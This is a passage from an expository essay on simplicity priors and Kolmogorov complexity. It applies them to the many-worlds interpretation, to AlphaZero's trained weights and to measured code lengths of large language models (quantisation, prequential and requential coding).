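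But program length can explain the neutrino case without penalizing a theory for how many objects it contains. The theory has to include the number seventeen million, which takes about 24 bits, and that alone makes it millions of times less probable than the version with one neutrino. The encyclopedia entry gives another reason. Beta decay also left half a unit of spin unaccounted for. If ten neutrinos shared it, each would have a spin of 1/20, and physicists would have to explain why they had never found 1/20 of a unit missing in any experiment. They could add a law that neutrinos always come in tens, but then the theory would have more laws as well as more particles. Many-worlds doesn't specify a number of worlds or need an extra law to produce them.

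### Bits of code and bits of memory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and on reasoning under uncertainty, answers the complaint in *Decoherence is Simple*. He argues that using Occam's razor requires a numerical measure of complexity. Solomonoff's prior measures complexity by the length of a program in bits, not by how much memory the program uses. A program for many-worlds needs to contain only the laws and a simple starting state. Running it generates the worlds, just as running Rule 30 generates its cells.

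Yudkowsky's rule penalizes a theory for whatever it has to mention explicitly, which can include objects as well as laws. Suppose someone knows where the balls lay before a billiards shot and which ones went in, and wants to reconstruct the shot. The rule penalizes an explanation with ten specific collisions more than one with five, because each collision requires particular balls to be in particular places.

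He illustrates this with a lottery that has sold all of its million tickets. "Someone will win" is certain, but "I will win" has to specify one ticket, which takes about 20 bits and matches the one-in-a-million chance of winning. A man who holds one ticket is therefore wrong to say that "I will win" is the simpler hypothesis because it involves one person instead of a million.

Yudkowsky argues that a longer hypothesis can overcome its low prior by predicting the results more precisely. If the same man wins the lottery ten times in a row, a theory on which the draws are fair needs about 199 bits to record the winners. A theory on which the lottery is rigged for him needs 20 bits for his name and perhaps 50 for the rule that one person always wins, or about 70 in total. The rigged theory has the shorter total from the fourth win onward.

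His other main example is a spaceship that travels so far away that, because the universe's expansion is accelerating, no signal from it can ever reach us again. The ship might continue on its way or vanish when we lose contact, and both hypotheses fit everything we will ever observe. If Occam's razor counted objects, it would favor the hypothesis that the ship vanishes, since that leaves fewer particles in the universe. But the known laws already imply that the ship continues. To make it vanish, we would have to add a law that things disappear when they cross our horizon, and if that law took 100 bits to describe, it would make the hypothesis about 10^30 times less probable. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) takes this further, arguing that someone who wants as few objects as possible should be a solipsist and treat everyone else as imaginary.

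Someone could also decline to say what happened to the ship. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, distinguishes leaving out an unneeded claim (the "razor of silence") from calling it false (the "razor of denial"). Probability theory supports silence, because "A and B" can never be more probable than "A". The same reasoning doesn't support "A and not B". A physicist who says only that quantum mechanics works wherever anyone has tested it therefore makes a safer claim than either side. But under a collapse theory the other branches don't exist, and that claim needs its own argument.

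Whether Yudkowsky's rule should still be called "Occam's razor" is a separate question from which kind of simplicity is a guide to truth. *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) takes the razor to concern only how much exists, and treats the simplicity of a theory's structure as a different virtue. Krizek (2017), in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*, reads William of Ockham's writings almost the opposite way, as advice about the symbols we use to describe experience. Some philosophers now restrict the razor to fundamental entities. On that version, many-worlds does well if the wavefunction is fundamental and the worlds are only patterns in it, though the encyclopedia reports an objection that scientists don't choose theories this way.

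### Is it wrong to charge for memory or time?

Yudkowsky is too strong in calling the complaint "bad math". If we divide each program's weight under the plain 2^−|p| prior by the number of steps the program takes, a run of t steps gets a penalty of log₂ t bits. The weights still sum to at most 1, so they are valid prior probabilities.

Even this mild penalty can count heavily against many-worlds. Suppose Angélica measures 300 atoms. One program generates all 2^300 possible records of her results, and another picks a single record at random. The two programs are about equally long, and each theory gives any particular record a probability of 2^−300, so the plain prior and the data barely distinguish them. But the first program takes about 2^300 times as many steps, so a penalty for time adds another 300 bits against it. A penalty for memory might add almost nothing, because the program can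 erase each record before it produces the next. Anyone who wants to penalize the use of resources therefore has to specify which resource and how much.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for not penalising a program's use of memory or time. The first is that amounts of memory and time "aren't mutually exclusive possibilities". Each bit of a program is either 0 or 1, so each added bit divides the available probability between two alternatives, whereas using more memory does not. This explains why long programs must get little weight, but it doesn't rule out also penalising slow ones.

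His second reason is historical. Astronomers once invoked Occam's razor against the suggestion that some faint clouds were distant galaxies, because it added so many stars. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would have a poor record. This is strong evidence against a fixed penalty per object. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms. At one bit each, the penalty would be about 600 times Lloyd's estimate for the storage of all the world's computers in 2001. A rival theory that treated every one of those stored bits as an unexplained coin flip would still be preferred, so chemists could never have collected enough evidence for atoms. The historical record is much weaker evidence against a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of objects, because a hundred billion galaxies would then add only about 37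 bits, which ordinary observations could soon outweigh.

There are also positive reasons to penalize hypotheses for the computation they require. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (2010) suggests changing Solomonoff's prior when the hypotheses concern states of the physical world. The unmodified prior makes a state likely if a short program produces it, even if the program runs for a very long time and the slightest disturbance would ruin the result. Real processes have limited time and are often disturbed, so the change makes sense for states that arise inside a universe. It is less clear that the laws of a whole universe should be penalized in the same way, since perhaps nothing has to compute them.

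In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber adopts the hypothesis that the universe is the output of a deterministic computation, drawn from a prior that favours fast programs. He predicts that large-scale quantum computers "will not work well", because the obvious way to simulate one takes resources that grow exponentially with its size. This prediction makes his penalty on slow programs testable. Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, bet $100,000 that the laws of physics allow such computers. If they work at scale, Schmidhuber's prior loses much of its appeal. Collapse theories could survive, because a quantum computer can rely on superpositions of its own parts without any superposition of people.

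Yudkowsky adds that a collapse theory needs a wavefunction too, and simulating one takes a lot of computation in any version of quantum mechanics. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* likewise notes that a collapse leaves another wavefunction, not a single classical world. A prior that penalises computation time therefore counts against both theories, though more heavily against many-worlds.

### Nobody has written the programs

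A commenter on the online essay *Occam's Razor* observes that nobody converts physical theories into their shortest programs and counts the bits, but suggests that this isn't necessary when one theory is another plus an extra postulate. Copenhagen seems to be many-worlds plus collapse, so its program should be longer. Tegmark similarly argues that the choice is "many worlds or many words".

The shortcut works only if the longer program contains all of the shorter one. A program that just follows the Schrödinger equation outputs amplitudes, which nobody observes. To predict what Angélica will see, the program also has to find her in the wavefunction and apply the Born rule, which sets the probability of an outcome equal to the squared size of its amplitude. A collapse program does much the same and then deletes the other branches. Supporters of many-worlds have tried to derive the Born rule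 from the rest of the theory, which would save some bits. According to Tegmark, these derivations were still controversial when physicists debated them at a conference in 2007.

The gap between the programs might therefore be small. In a practical calculation, deleting the other branches could take one line of code. Saying exactly when to delete them is harder, because "measurement" is vague. Some collapse theories replace it with a random physical process that needs a few new constants, which might add a few dozen bits or a few hundred. A gap of only a few dozen bits would be too small to trust. Aaronson, in *Interpretive cards (MWI, Bohm, Copenhagen)*, calls many-worlds clearly the best interpretation "as long as we leave ourselves out of the picture". It is much less clear which program is shorter once it has to predict what we observe.

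### Source code or predictions?

Even if someone did write the programs, their lengths might not be the right thing to compare, because different programs can compute the same function. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives the example of sorting a list, which programmers can do with bubblesort, quicksort or mergesort. Physicists can likewise write classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian form, which look different but are mathematically equivalent. If the Hamiltonian program were ten bits shorter, it would be absurd to conclude that Hamiltonian mechanics was a thousand times more likely to be true than Lagrangian mechanics.

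One remedy is to define a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs its predictions, regardless of how the theory's own program works. The two forms of classical mechanics then have equal complexity. But if many-worlds and Copenhagen always make the same predictions, they also have equal complexity, and a simplicity prior can't favour either. Solomonoff's method of prediction already combines such theories by adding up their weights. The shorter program contributes more to the total, but the total only forecasts observations, and the forecast is the same whether or not the other branches exist.

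Defenders of many-worlds can reply that it and collapse theories don't always make the same predictions. If collapse happens whenever a person makes a measurement, Deutsch's proposed experiment on a simulated observer would show no interference, while many-worlds predicts that it would. The two theories then compute different functions, so their shortest programs can differ in length. This reply works only against a collapse theory that specifies when collapse happens. If the collapse is always placed just beyond the latest experiment, there is no fixed function whose shortest program could be measured.

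The spaceship raises a harder problem for comparing hypotheses only by their predictions. "The ship continues" and "the ship vanishes" predict the same observations, so this approach treats them as one hypothesis, and the prior can't tell us whether the ship still exists. Anyone confident that it does has to consider what happens inside the program as well. But some differences inside a program plainly don't matter. Two programs for the same physics might define the real numbers in different standard ways, one as infinite strings of digits and the other as cuts that divide the fractions into a lower and an upper set, and nobody thinks nature uses one definition rather than the other. We would need a way to tell which parts of a program describe the world and which only serve the calculation, and counting bits doesn't provide one.

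### Simple and possibly false

A prior based only on program length does not penalize a theory for the number of worlds itself. This is true whichever theory has the shorter program, and also if we compare only their predictions. Many-worlds could still be false, but a critic who wants to penalize it for its number of worlds has to adopt a different prior and defend it.

Aaronson accepts that many-worlds doesn't violate Occam's razor. He calls it the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, provided that the theory applies to the whole universe and nobody discovers anything that changes it. He wouldn't give odds much more informative than 50/50 that quantum mechanics extends unchanged to everyday objects and the gravity of the entire universe. Physicists have never tested the theory where gravity should matter, and he describes a proposed experiment that would look for a superposition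 of two slightly different gravitational fields. He expects the experiment to confirm quantum mechanics, but if the interference didn't appear, the case for the other worlds could fail too.

A shorter program would not protect many-worlds from such a result. Suppose its program were 100 bits shorter than a collapse theory's. In an idealised interference test, many-worlds might predict that a detector clicks 99 per cent of the time, and the collapse theory that it clicks half the time. If the detector did click half the time, each run would favour collapse by about 2.3 bits on average, so about 43 runs would cancel the 100-bit advantage.

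## AlphaZero: a large network made by a short program

AlphaZero is a small-scale case in which people wrote a short program, ran it and kept the large network it produced. They can't do this for the universe, because nobody has written a complete program for it and nobody could run one. The AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 as a method for training neural networks to play board games. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest (DeepMind, 2018). Chess programmers still use the method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a later network of the same family that plays at grandmaster level even without looking ahead.

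### Learning from games against itself

Stockfish at that time judged positions by hand-designed features, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything about chess that AlphaZero was given instead: the rules, a way of encoding the board and moves as grids, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much it explores at random) and a limit on game length. It had no human games or opening book.

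The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first. To choose a move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, running 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation tends to follow moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result, and the program averages this forecast into its estimate for every move that led there.

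The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply, which the search can discover. Braun's AlphaZero-style network has a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than their opponent wins about three-quarters of the time.

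AlphaZero uses the search to teach the network. The program plays a game against itself, then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast, πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave to that move. The last term discourages large weights, θ. The forecast therefore moves towards the real result, and the move probabilities move towards the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search better. For chess, the program played 44 million games and adjusted the weights 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time.

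### A bound on the trained weights

When an agent learns from observations, the bound on the length of its description normally includes the observations as well as the learning program. AlphaZero's observations are its own games, and the program can compute all of them.

At any moment, the state of the training run consists of the current weights, the stored games and the internal state of a random-number generator. One fixed procedure, which includes the rules of chess, turns this state into the next one. A random seed determines the first state. Applying the procedure N times gives the final weights, so by the inequality for computed outputs,

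K(final weights) ≤ K(rules) + K(training program) + K(seed) + K(N) + c

This bound doesn't include the 44 million games, because the program generates them by self-play. If the games came from outside, they would have to be counted too. Assuming an average of 100 moves per game and 5 bits per move, they would add 22 billion bits.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound either. The training program has to specify the number and width of the network's layers, but that takes only a few digits. The bound covers the whole agent, not just its network, because the training program already contains the rules and the search that AlphaZero uses when it plays.

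### The bits for chess

To put numbers on this, we first need the size of the network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) states that AlphaZero used the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes that network layer by layer. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) confirms that the main body of the chess version had 19 blocks with two convolutional layers each.

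Each of those 38 layers has 256 filters, and each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch of the board across 256 channels. That makes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights per layer, or about 22.4 million for the 38 layers. The first layer, which takes 119 input grids, adds 274,176 weights. The output layers bring the total to about 23 million. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up about 736 million bits, or 92 megabytes.

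The lengths of the programs in this table are assumptions, and they are meant to be generous.

| Part of the description | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of chess and board encoding | 80,000 | assumes 10 kilobytes |
| Training program, including the search | 800,000 | assumes 100 kilobytes |
| Supporting software | 80,000,000 | assumes 10 megabytes |
| Random seed | 64 | assumes a standard seed |
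| Number of steps | 20 | 700,000 is less than 2^20 |
| **Total** | **about 81 million** | |
| Weights written out directly | about 736 million | 23 million weights, assuming 32 bits each |

The weights are about nine times as long as the description that generates them. Under a simplicity prior, counting the weights instead of the program would make the agent less probable by a factor of about 2^655,000,000. Even if 16 bits per weight were enough, the weights would take 368 million bits.

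The figure for supporting software is the easiest to dispute, because a full installation of a modern machine-learning library can take gigabytes, more than the weights. But most of that code supports other models and other hardware, or makes the calculations faster. AlphaZero's training needs only ordinary arithmetic, a few kinds of layer and the derivatives of those layers, and a programmer could write this as plain loops. The loops would run extremely slowly, but K doesn't depend on running time. If the plain version took 100 kilobytes, the total would fall to about 1.7 million bits, and the weights would be more than 400 times as long as that.

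Any chess knowledge the programmers put into the training program would already be in the count, since the count covers the whole program. There also can't be much of it, because DeepMind used the same algorithm for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, changing little besides the rules, the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the adjustments. OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games and learning algorithms, includes a version of the algorithm in which the user just names the game. Networks for all three games would take about 2.2 billion bits to write out, but the rules of shogi and Go might add only 160,000 bits to the description.

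Later chess networks show that parameter count has little to do with program length. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network of 243 million parameters, about ten times as many as AlphaZero's, on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself, as AlphaZero did. A program that generated the weights from scratch would have to train the earlier network first, so it might need another 100 kilobytes or so of training code. That is about 800,000 bits, compared with 7.8 billion bits in the weights.

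Braun's network has 6.32 million parameters, less than a third as many as AlphaZero's. But to train it in two and a half days on eight graphics processors, Braun added features that AlphaZero lacked. The network grows during training, some games restart from saved positions, and the network is trained on two extra prediction tasks. The training program is therefore probably longer than AlphaZero's. If so, ranking the two networks by parameter count would give the wrong order for description length.

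### Random seeds and hardware noise

AlphaZero's training uses random numbers to set the 23 million starting weights and to influence moves in every game. If these numbers came from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, a description that recorded them all would be longer than one that listed the final weights. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) observes that a random start gives the weights high complexity, though the function they compute may still be simple.

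A pseudorandom generator avoids this extra length by computing all the random numbers from a short seed. Finzi and colleagues explain that one widely used library does this by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Using pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones shouldn't make AlphaZero play worse, by an argument that Finzi and colleagues make about sorting algorithms and that applies equally well here. If training with pseudorandom numbers reliably produced weaker players, training a player and measuring its strength would be a practical test for telling the generator's output from true randomness. No practical test can do this for a cryptographically secure generator. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

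The choice of random seed doesn't seem to matter much. In the 2018 report, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and reached similar strength in every run, so a seed as simple as the number 1 would probably work.

Hardware noise is harder to remove. AlphaGo Zero played games and trained its network at the same time on different machines, so a small delay could change which games the network learned from next. Rounding can also make two runs with the same seed end with different weights, because processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1.

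A description that reproduces the exact weights DeepMind obtained would have to record these accidents. One unpredictable bit in each of the 44 million games would add 44 million bits. At more than about 15 bits per game, printing the weights directly would be shorter. So DeepMind's own weights may have no description much shorter than themselves.

But an argument about capable agents rarely needs those exact weights. Running the whole training process on a single processor in a fixed order would produce a different network, and the repeated runs suggest that it would play about as well. A simplicity prior gives the class of strong chess players at least as much probability as its simplest member. The extra bits lower the probability only of the hypothesis that the agent is the exact network DeepMind trained.

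The same reasoning works without a training algorithm. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers drawing complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. With a good pseudorandom generator, the seed and the number of draws are enough to specify the network. If one in 2^1,000 sets of weights fits, the number of draws takes about 1,000 bits to write, however many weights the network has. This search would take far too long to run, whereas AlphaZero's training took only hours.

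### Forty-five thousand processor-hours

Training still took a great deal of computation. According to the 2018 report, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips ran for about nine hours to generate the chess games. That is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the total at 1.1 × 10^20 arithmetic operations.

The plain 2^−|p| prior ignores the computation needed to produce the weights. A penalty of log₂ t bits for a run of t steps would add only about 67 bits, if each operation counts as one step. But for someone who wants to play chess soon, a 92-megabyte file of weights is much more useful than a 10-megabyte program that takes 45,000 chip-hours to produce it.

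### Whether AlphaZero learned anything

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show what Kolmogorov complexity misses by leaving out computation. AlphaZero started with only the rules and a short program, but it discovered openings, tactics and long-term strategy, and needed megabytes of weights to store them. Finzi and colleagues write that it "is clearly missing the mark" to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing because it started with so little.

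There is good evidence that these networks contain chess knowledge. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be read off the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula, and found strong evidence of surprisingly complex ones. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which a related network, playing a lost position against Stockfish, drew by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down. Their largest network gave the resulting position a 76 per cent chance of a draw, while Stockfish still evaluated it as an easy win for itself after searching 11 billion positions.

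None of this conflicts with the bound. Given the rules and the training program, specifying the weights takes fewer than 100 bits plus a constant if time is unlimited. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the bits needed to specify the network, so it doesn't reflect what the network allows a player to do in the next minute.

In principle, a short program could play chess perfectly. It would start from every finished position and work backwards, labelling each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw with best play. It would need only the rules and this procedure, so it would be shorter than AlphaZero's training program. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. At a billion billion positions per second, the calculation would take around 200 billion times the age of the universe. The complete solution of chess therefore has barely more Kolmogorov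 complexity than the rules. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure knowledge, since people can know the rules without knowing how to play perfectly.

So AlphaZero's weights can add very little to the description of its program and still contain a great deal that it learned. Epiplexity, the time-limited measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, is meant to capture how much the weights contain of what it learned. Their objection raises a doubt about using a simplicity prior to predict what training will produce, since real training time is always limited.

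### What is special about a closed game

AlphaZero shows that a capable agent with a large learned network can have a short description. The same could be true of any agent with a short learning program, as long as a short program can also generate all its experience. The second condition is unusually easy to meet in chess because the rules are exact and complete, both players see the whole board, every game has a definite result, and the program can play any number of games.

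The rules also provide some of the predictions we would expect from a world-model. During the search, they give the exact position that follows each move, so the network only has to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A household robot has no such rulebook, and would have to learn what happens when it pushes a glass towards the edge of a table. AlphaZero therefore shows that a large learned part of an agent can have a short description, but AlphaZero did not learn how its world works from scratch.

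Agents outside closed games also need facts that no short program is likely to generate. If a robot trains in a simulated kitchen, the description has to include the simulator, along with any floor plans and photographs its designers put in. If the robot trains in real kitchens, the description has to include whatever it observed there and couldn't have predicted.

Even chess has facts of this kind. In two of the published games against Stockfish, AlphaZero played the opening that people call the Berlin Defence. It found the moves by playing 44 million games against itself, but more games would not have taught it the name. A model that learns from human writing can learn the name, and a description of that model may need extra bits for it.

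## Large language models: parameter count against measured code length

In 2022, a commenter on the forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* wrote that training tends to find models with short descriptions. Someone replied with the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, and asked, "what is the short description of it?" The commenter answered that "short" was relative and "could be 500 gigabytes", and admitted the word was misleading.

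The 500 gigabytes conceded in that answer is more than a plain list of the weights would need, since 175 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 350 gigabytes. The question was also based on a mistaken assumption, because the number of weights doesn't determine the length of the shortest description. Neither the question nor the answer was based on a measurement. Researchers have since measured how many bits trained language models contain, and the results for a single model can differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on the method.

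The exchange also included a good counterexample, a model that only multiplies its input by one large square matrix of parameters. In general, the behaviour of such a model has no description shorter than the matrix. By the counting argument, this is right for a matrix of random numbers. But training doesn't choose numbers at random, so for a trained model we have to ask where the weights came from.

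### Adding the training text

AlphaZero's weights have a short description because its training program generated all the games it learned from. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. A program that rebuilds the weights by repeating the training needs that text, so the bound becomes

K(weights) ≤ K(training program) + K(training text) + K(seed) + c

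GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Each token takes about 15.6 bits to write out directly, so the text takes 4.7 trillion bits. The weights take 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. So for GPT-3, repeating the training on uncompressed text gives a worse bound on description length than copying the weights.

Nobody knows a short program that prints the text. Simulating the laws of physics wouldn't help, because the program would also need the text's address in Tegmark's wavefunction, which would be about as long as the text's own shortest description. A good language model can compress the text to about 3 bits per token, because it makes most tokens much easier to predict. But the compressed text still contains a great deal that the model never learns, such as the exact wording of most sentences, so a tight bound on the model's description length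 has to exclude those bits.

### Compressing the file of weights

The most direct method shortens the list of weights without using the text. A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes bN bits. Quantisation reduces b by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 such values. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods get down to 4 bits or fewer with only a minor loss in performance.

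Other methods delete weights that hardly matter, or replace a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if it is the product of a 1,000-by-10 matrix and a 10-by-1,000 matrix, 20,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

A 4-bit file bounds the description length of the rounded model, which computes a slightly different function from the original. This rarely matters in an argument about capable agents, provided the rounded model is about as capable.

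More importantly, the compressed file still grows in proportion to N, however little the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues imagine a network with billions of parameters that starts from random weights and trains on only a few examples. The training program, the seed and the examples describe this network in very few bits. But its weights still look like random numbers, so rounding them, deleting some or factoring the matrices won't recover the short description. A method that stores every weight separately needs at least 1 bit per weight.

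### Prequential coding

Prequential coding avoids the weights by sending the training data in a form that lets the receiver repeat the training. Suppose Alice wants to send a text to Bob. They begin with identical untrained networks and agree on a training program and a seed. Alice encodes the first batch of text using the network's predictions, which takes log₂ 1/P₀(Z₀) bits, where P₀(Z₀) is the probability that the untrained network gave to that batch. Bob decodes the batch with his own copy. Both then train their networks on it and arrive at the same new weights, which they use for the next batch. After M batches, Alice has sent

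L = Σ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ), for i from 0 to M − 1

where Pᵢ is the network after i batches. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs per token, so L is the area under the loss curve, the graph of the loss against the number of tokens read. Bob ends up with both the text and the final weights, although Alice never sent a weight. Apart from the training program, the seed and a constant, L is therefore a strict upper bound on the complexity of the text and the weights together, and so on that of the weights alone.

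In an early demonstration, Blier and Ollivier (*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, 2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of 50,000 small photographs to someone who already has the photographs. Sending the labels directly takes 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network first would take at least 428 million bits with 32-bit weights, or at least 14 million with the compression methods of the time. Prequential coding took 45,300 bits, and the resulting network classified 93.3 per cent of new photographs correctly.

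Since Bob can rebuild the network, its description given the photographs and the training program is at most about 45,300 bits long. That figure excludes the photographs, which take more than a billion bits uncompressed. A language model has no such uncounted inputs, because the text it reads is also the text it has to predict.

This makes prequential codes long for language models. Even a perfect predictor of English would often give the next word a low probability, and less probable words take more bits to encode. Qiu and colleagues split the expected code length into the entropy of the data and the extra bits due to the model's imperfect predictions. The entropy part grows with every token, even after the model has stopped learning.

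### The area above the final loss

To estimate how many of the bits belong to the model, researchers subtract the length of the text when the finished model encodes it:

model's share ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

The model's share of the code length is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If a model encodes 1,000 tokens at an average of 5 bits each while learning, and the finished model would need 3 bits each, the whole code takes 5,000 bits, of which 3,000 encode the text given the model and 2,000 are the model's share. This share is near zero for random text, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple text, because the loss falls almost at once.

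The formula relies on the symmetry of information, the theorem that K(weights) equals K(text and weights) minus K(text|weights), up to small terms. The epiplexity paper by Finzi and colleagues explains why the estimate is not a strict upper bound. Each measured length is only an upper bound on the complexity it stands for, so if the length we subtract is too high, the difference can come out too low.

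In the example, suppose the text and weights together do have a complexity of 5,000 bits, but a cleverer program could recover the text from the weights with only 1,000 more bits instead of 3,000. The weights would then need about 4,000 bits, twice the estimate. This could happen because the exact weights carry traces of every batch. A program with unlimited time could try every possible text and keep those that would have produced these exact weights. The model's own predictions don't use those traces, so the estimate can miss many of the bits in the exact weights.

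Finzi and colleagues add that even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take much longer to run than the original training. That is a problem for epiplexity, which has a time limit, but not for a simplicity prior based only on program length.

The estimate is still useful for seeing how the model's share grows. In Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, the starting point is a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after k tokens:

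R(N, k) = E + A/N^α + B/k^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Subtracting the final loss from the loss at each step cancels E and A/N^α. Summing the remainder over D tokens gives about B · β/(1 − β) · D^(1−β). With the fitted value β = 0.37, this sum grows as D^0.63, so doubling the text multiplies it by about 1.55. Its bits per token therefore fall as D grows, because later text repeats much of what the model learned from earlier text.

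### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues designed requential coding to give a strict bound that doesn't include the entropy of the text. It describes a student model that learns from samples it generated itself and a teacher model selected. The teacher normally learns from real text, but the receiver never needs that text.

The bent coin from the discussion of two-part codes shows how this saves bits. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of one half, while the teacher gives the correct probability, nine-tenths. The sender samples imaginary tosses from the student, using a pseudorandom generator whose seed the receiver also has. The sender accepts every head but only one in nine tails, so nine-tenths of the accepted tosses are heads, and transmits only their positions in the list of samples. The receiver regenerates the accepted tosses, trains an identical student on them, and is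 ready for the next message.

With the most efficient ways of choosing, the cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

Q is the teacher's probability for each possible sample x, and P is the student's. For the coin, the divergence is about 0.53 bits per toss. Once the student also expects 90 per cent heads, the divergence is zero and further tosses add almost nothing to the code length. Prequential coding would still use about 0.47 bits per toss to record which ones landed tails.

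Over a whole training run, the expected length is at most

Σ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + κ]

where t counts the batches and κ is a constant below 5.21. Qiu and colleagues also prove that the actual length normally stays close to its expected value. For a batch with a divergence of 100,000 bits, the last two terms add only about 38 bits, so the total is essentially the divergence. Like the prequential code, it leaves out the fixed cost of the training program, the network's layout and the seed.

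Finding the message for such a batch would require searching roughly 2^100,000 proposals, which is infeasible, so Qiu and colleagues compute the code's length without producing the code. They draw samples directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. For Kolmogorov complexity, the short code only has to exist. Decoding it would take about as much computation as ordinary training, so even a prior that penalises running time would give little reason to reject it.

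The bound applies exactly to the student but not to the teacher. If a company has already trained a model in the usual way, requential coding describes a student that imitates the model, not the model itself. An argument about whether capable models are simple can use the student instead, as long as the student performs about as well as the teacher.

The code can also be longer than necessary. Its length only increases during training, so it still includes the bits for things the student learned early and later forgot. The length also depends on the teacher. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also paused the student from time to time, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and retrained the teacher until it recovered its earlier loss. This usually leaves the teacher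 equally good but closer to the student.

### One model, six lengths

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia, an open family of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have been trained on about 138 billion tokens. The table uses a loss of about 2.9 bits per token for this model, a typical value in their paper, and leaves out the training program, which is tiny by comparison.

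| Description | Billions of bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, uncompressed | about 2,150 | 15.6 bits per token |
| Prequential code for text and weights | about 450 | 2.9 bits per token, plus the model's estimated share |
| File of weights | about 110 | 16 bits per parameter |
| Prequential estimate of the model's share | about 50 | formula fitted to the Pythia family |
| Quantised weights | about 28 | 4 bits per parameter |
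| Requential code for a similar student | about 7 | assumes 1 bit per parameter |

The first three rows are upper bounds on the code length of the exact weights. The 4-bit file describes a rounded version of the model. The prequential estimate comes from the fitted formula 6 × 10⁵ · N^0.5 and isn't a strict bound. The last row applies to Pythia the rate of about 1 bit per parameter that Qiu and colleagues found for other language models trained at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

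The longest description in the table is about 300 times as long as the shortest. Even choosing between the two files of weights changes the prior probability by a factor of about 2^83,000,000,000. So anyone who cites a language model's description length has to say which description they mean.

For this model, the simpler method, a 4-bit file, gives a shorter code length than the prequential estimate. But the file's length grows in proportion to N, while the estimate grows as the square root of N, so the estimate becomes the shorter of the two above roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters.

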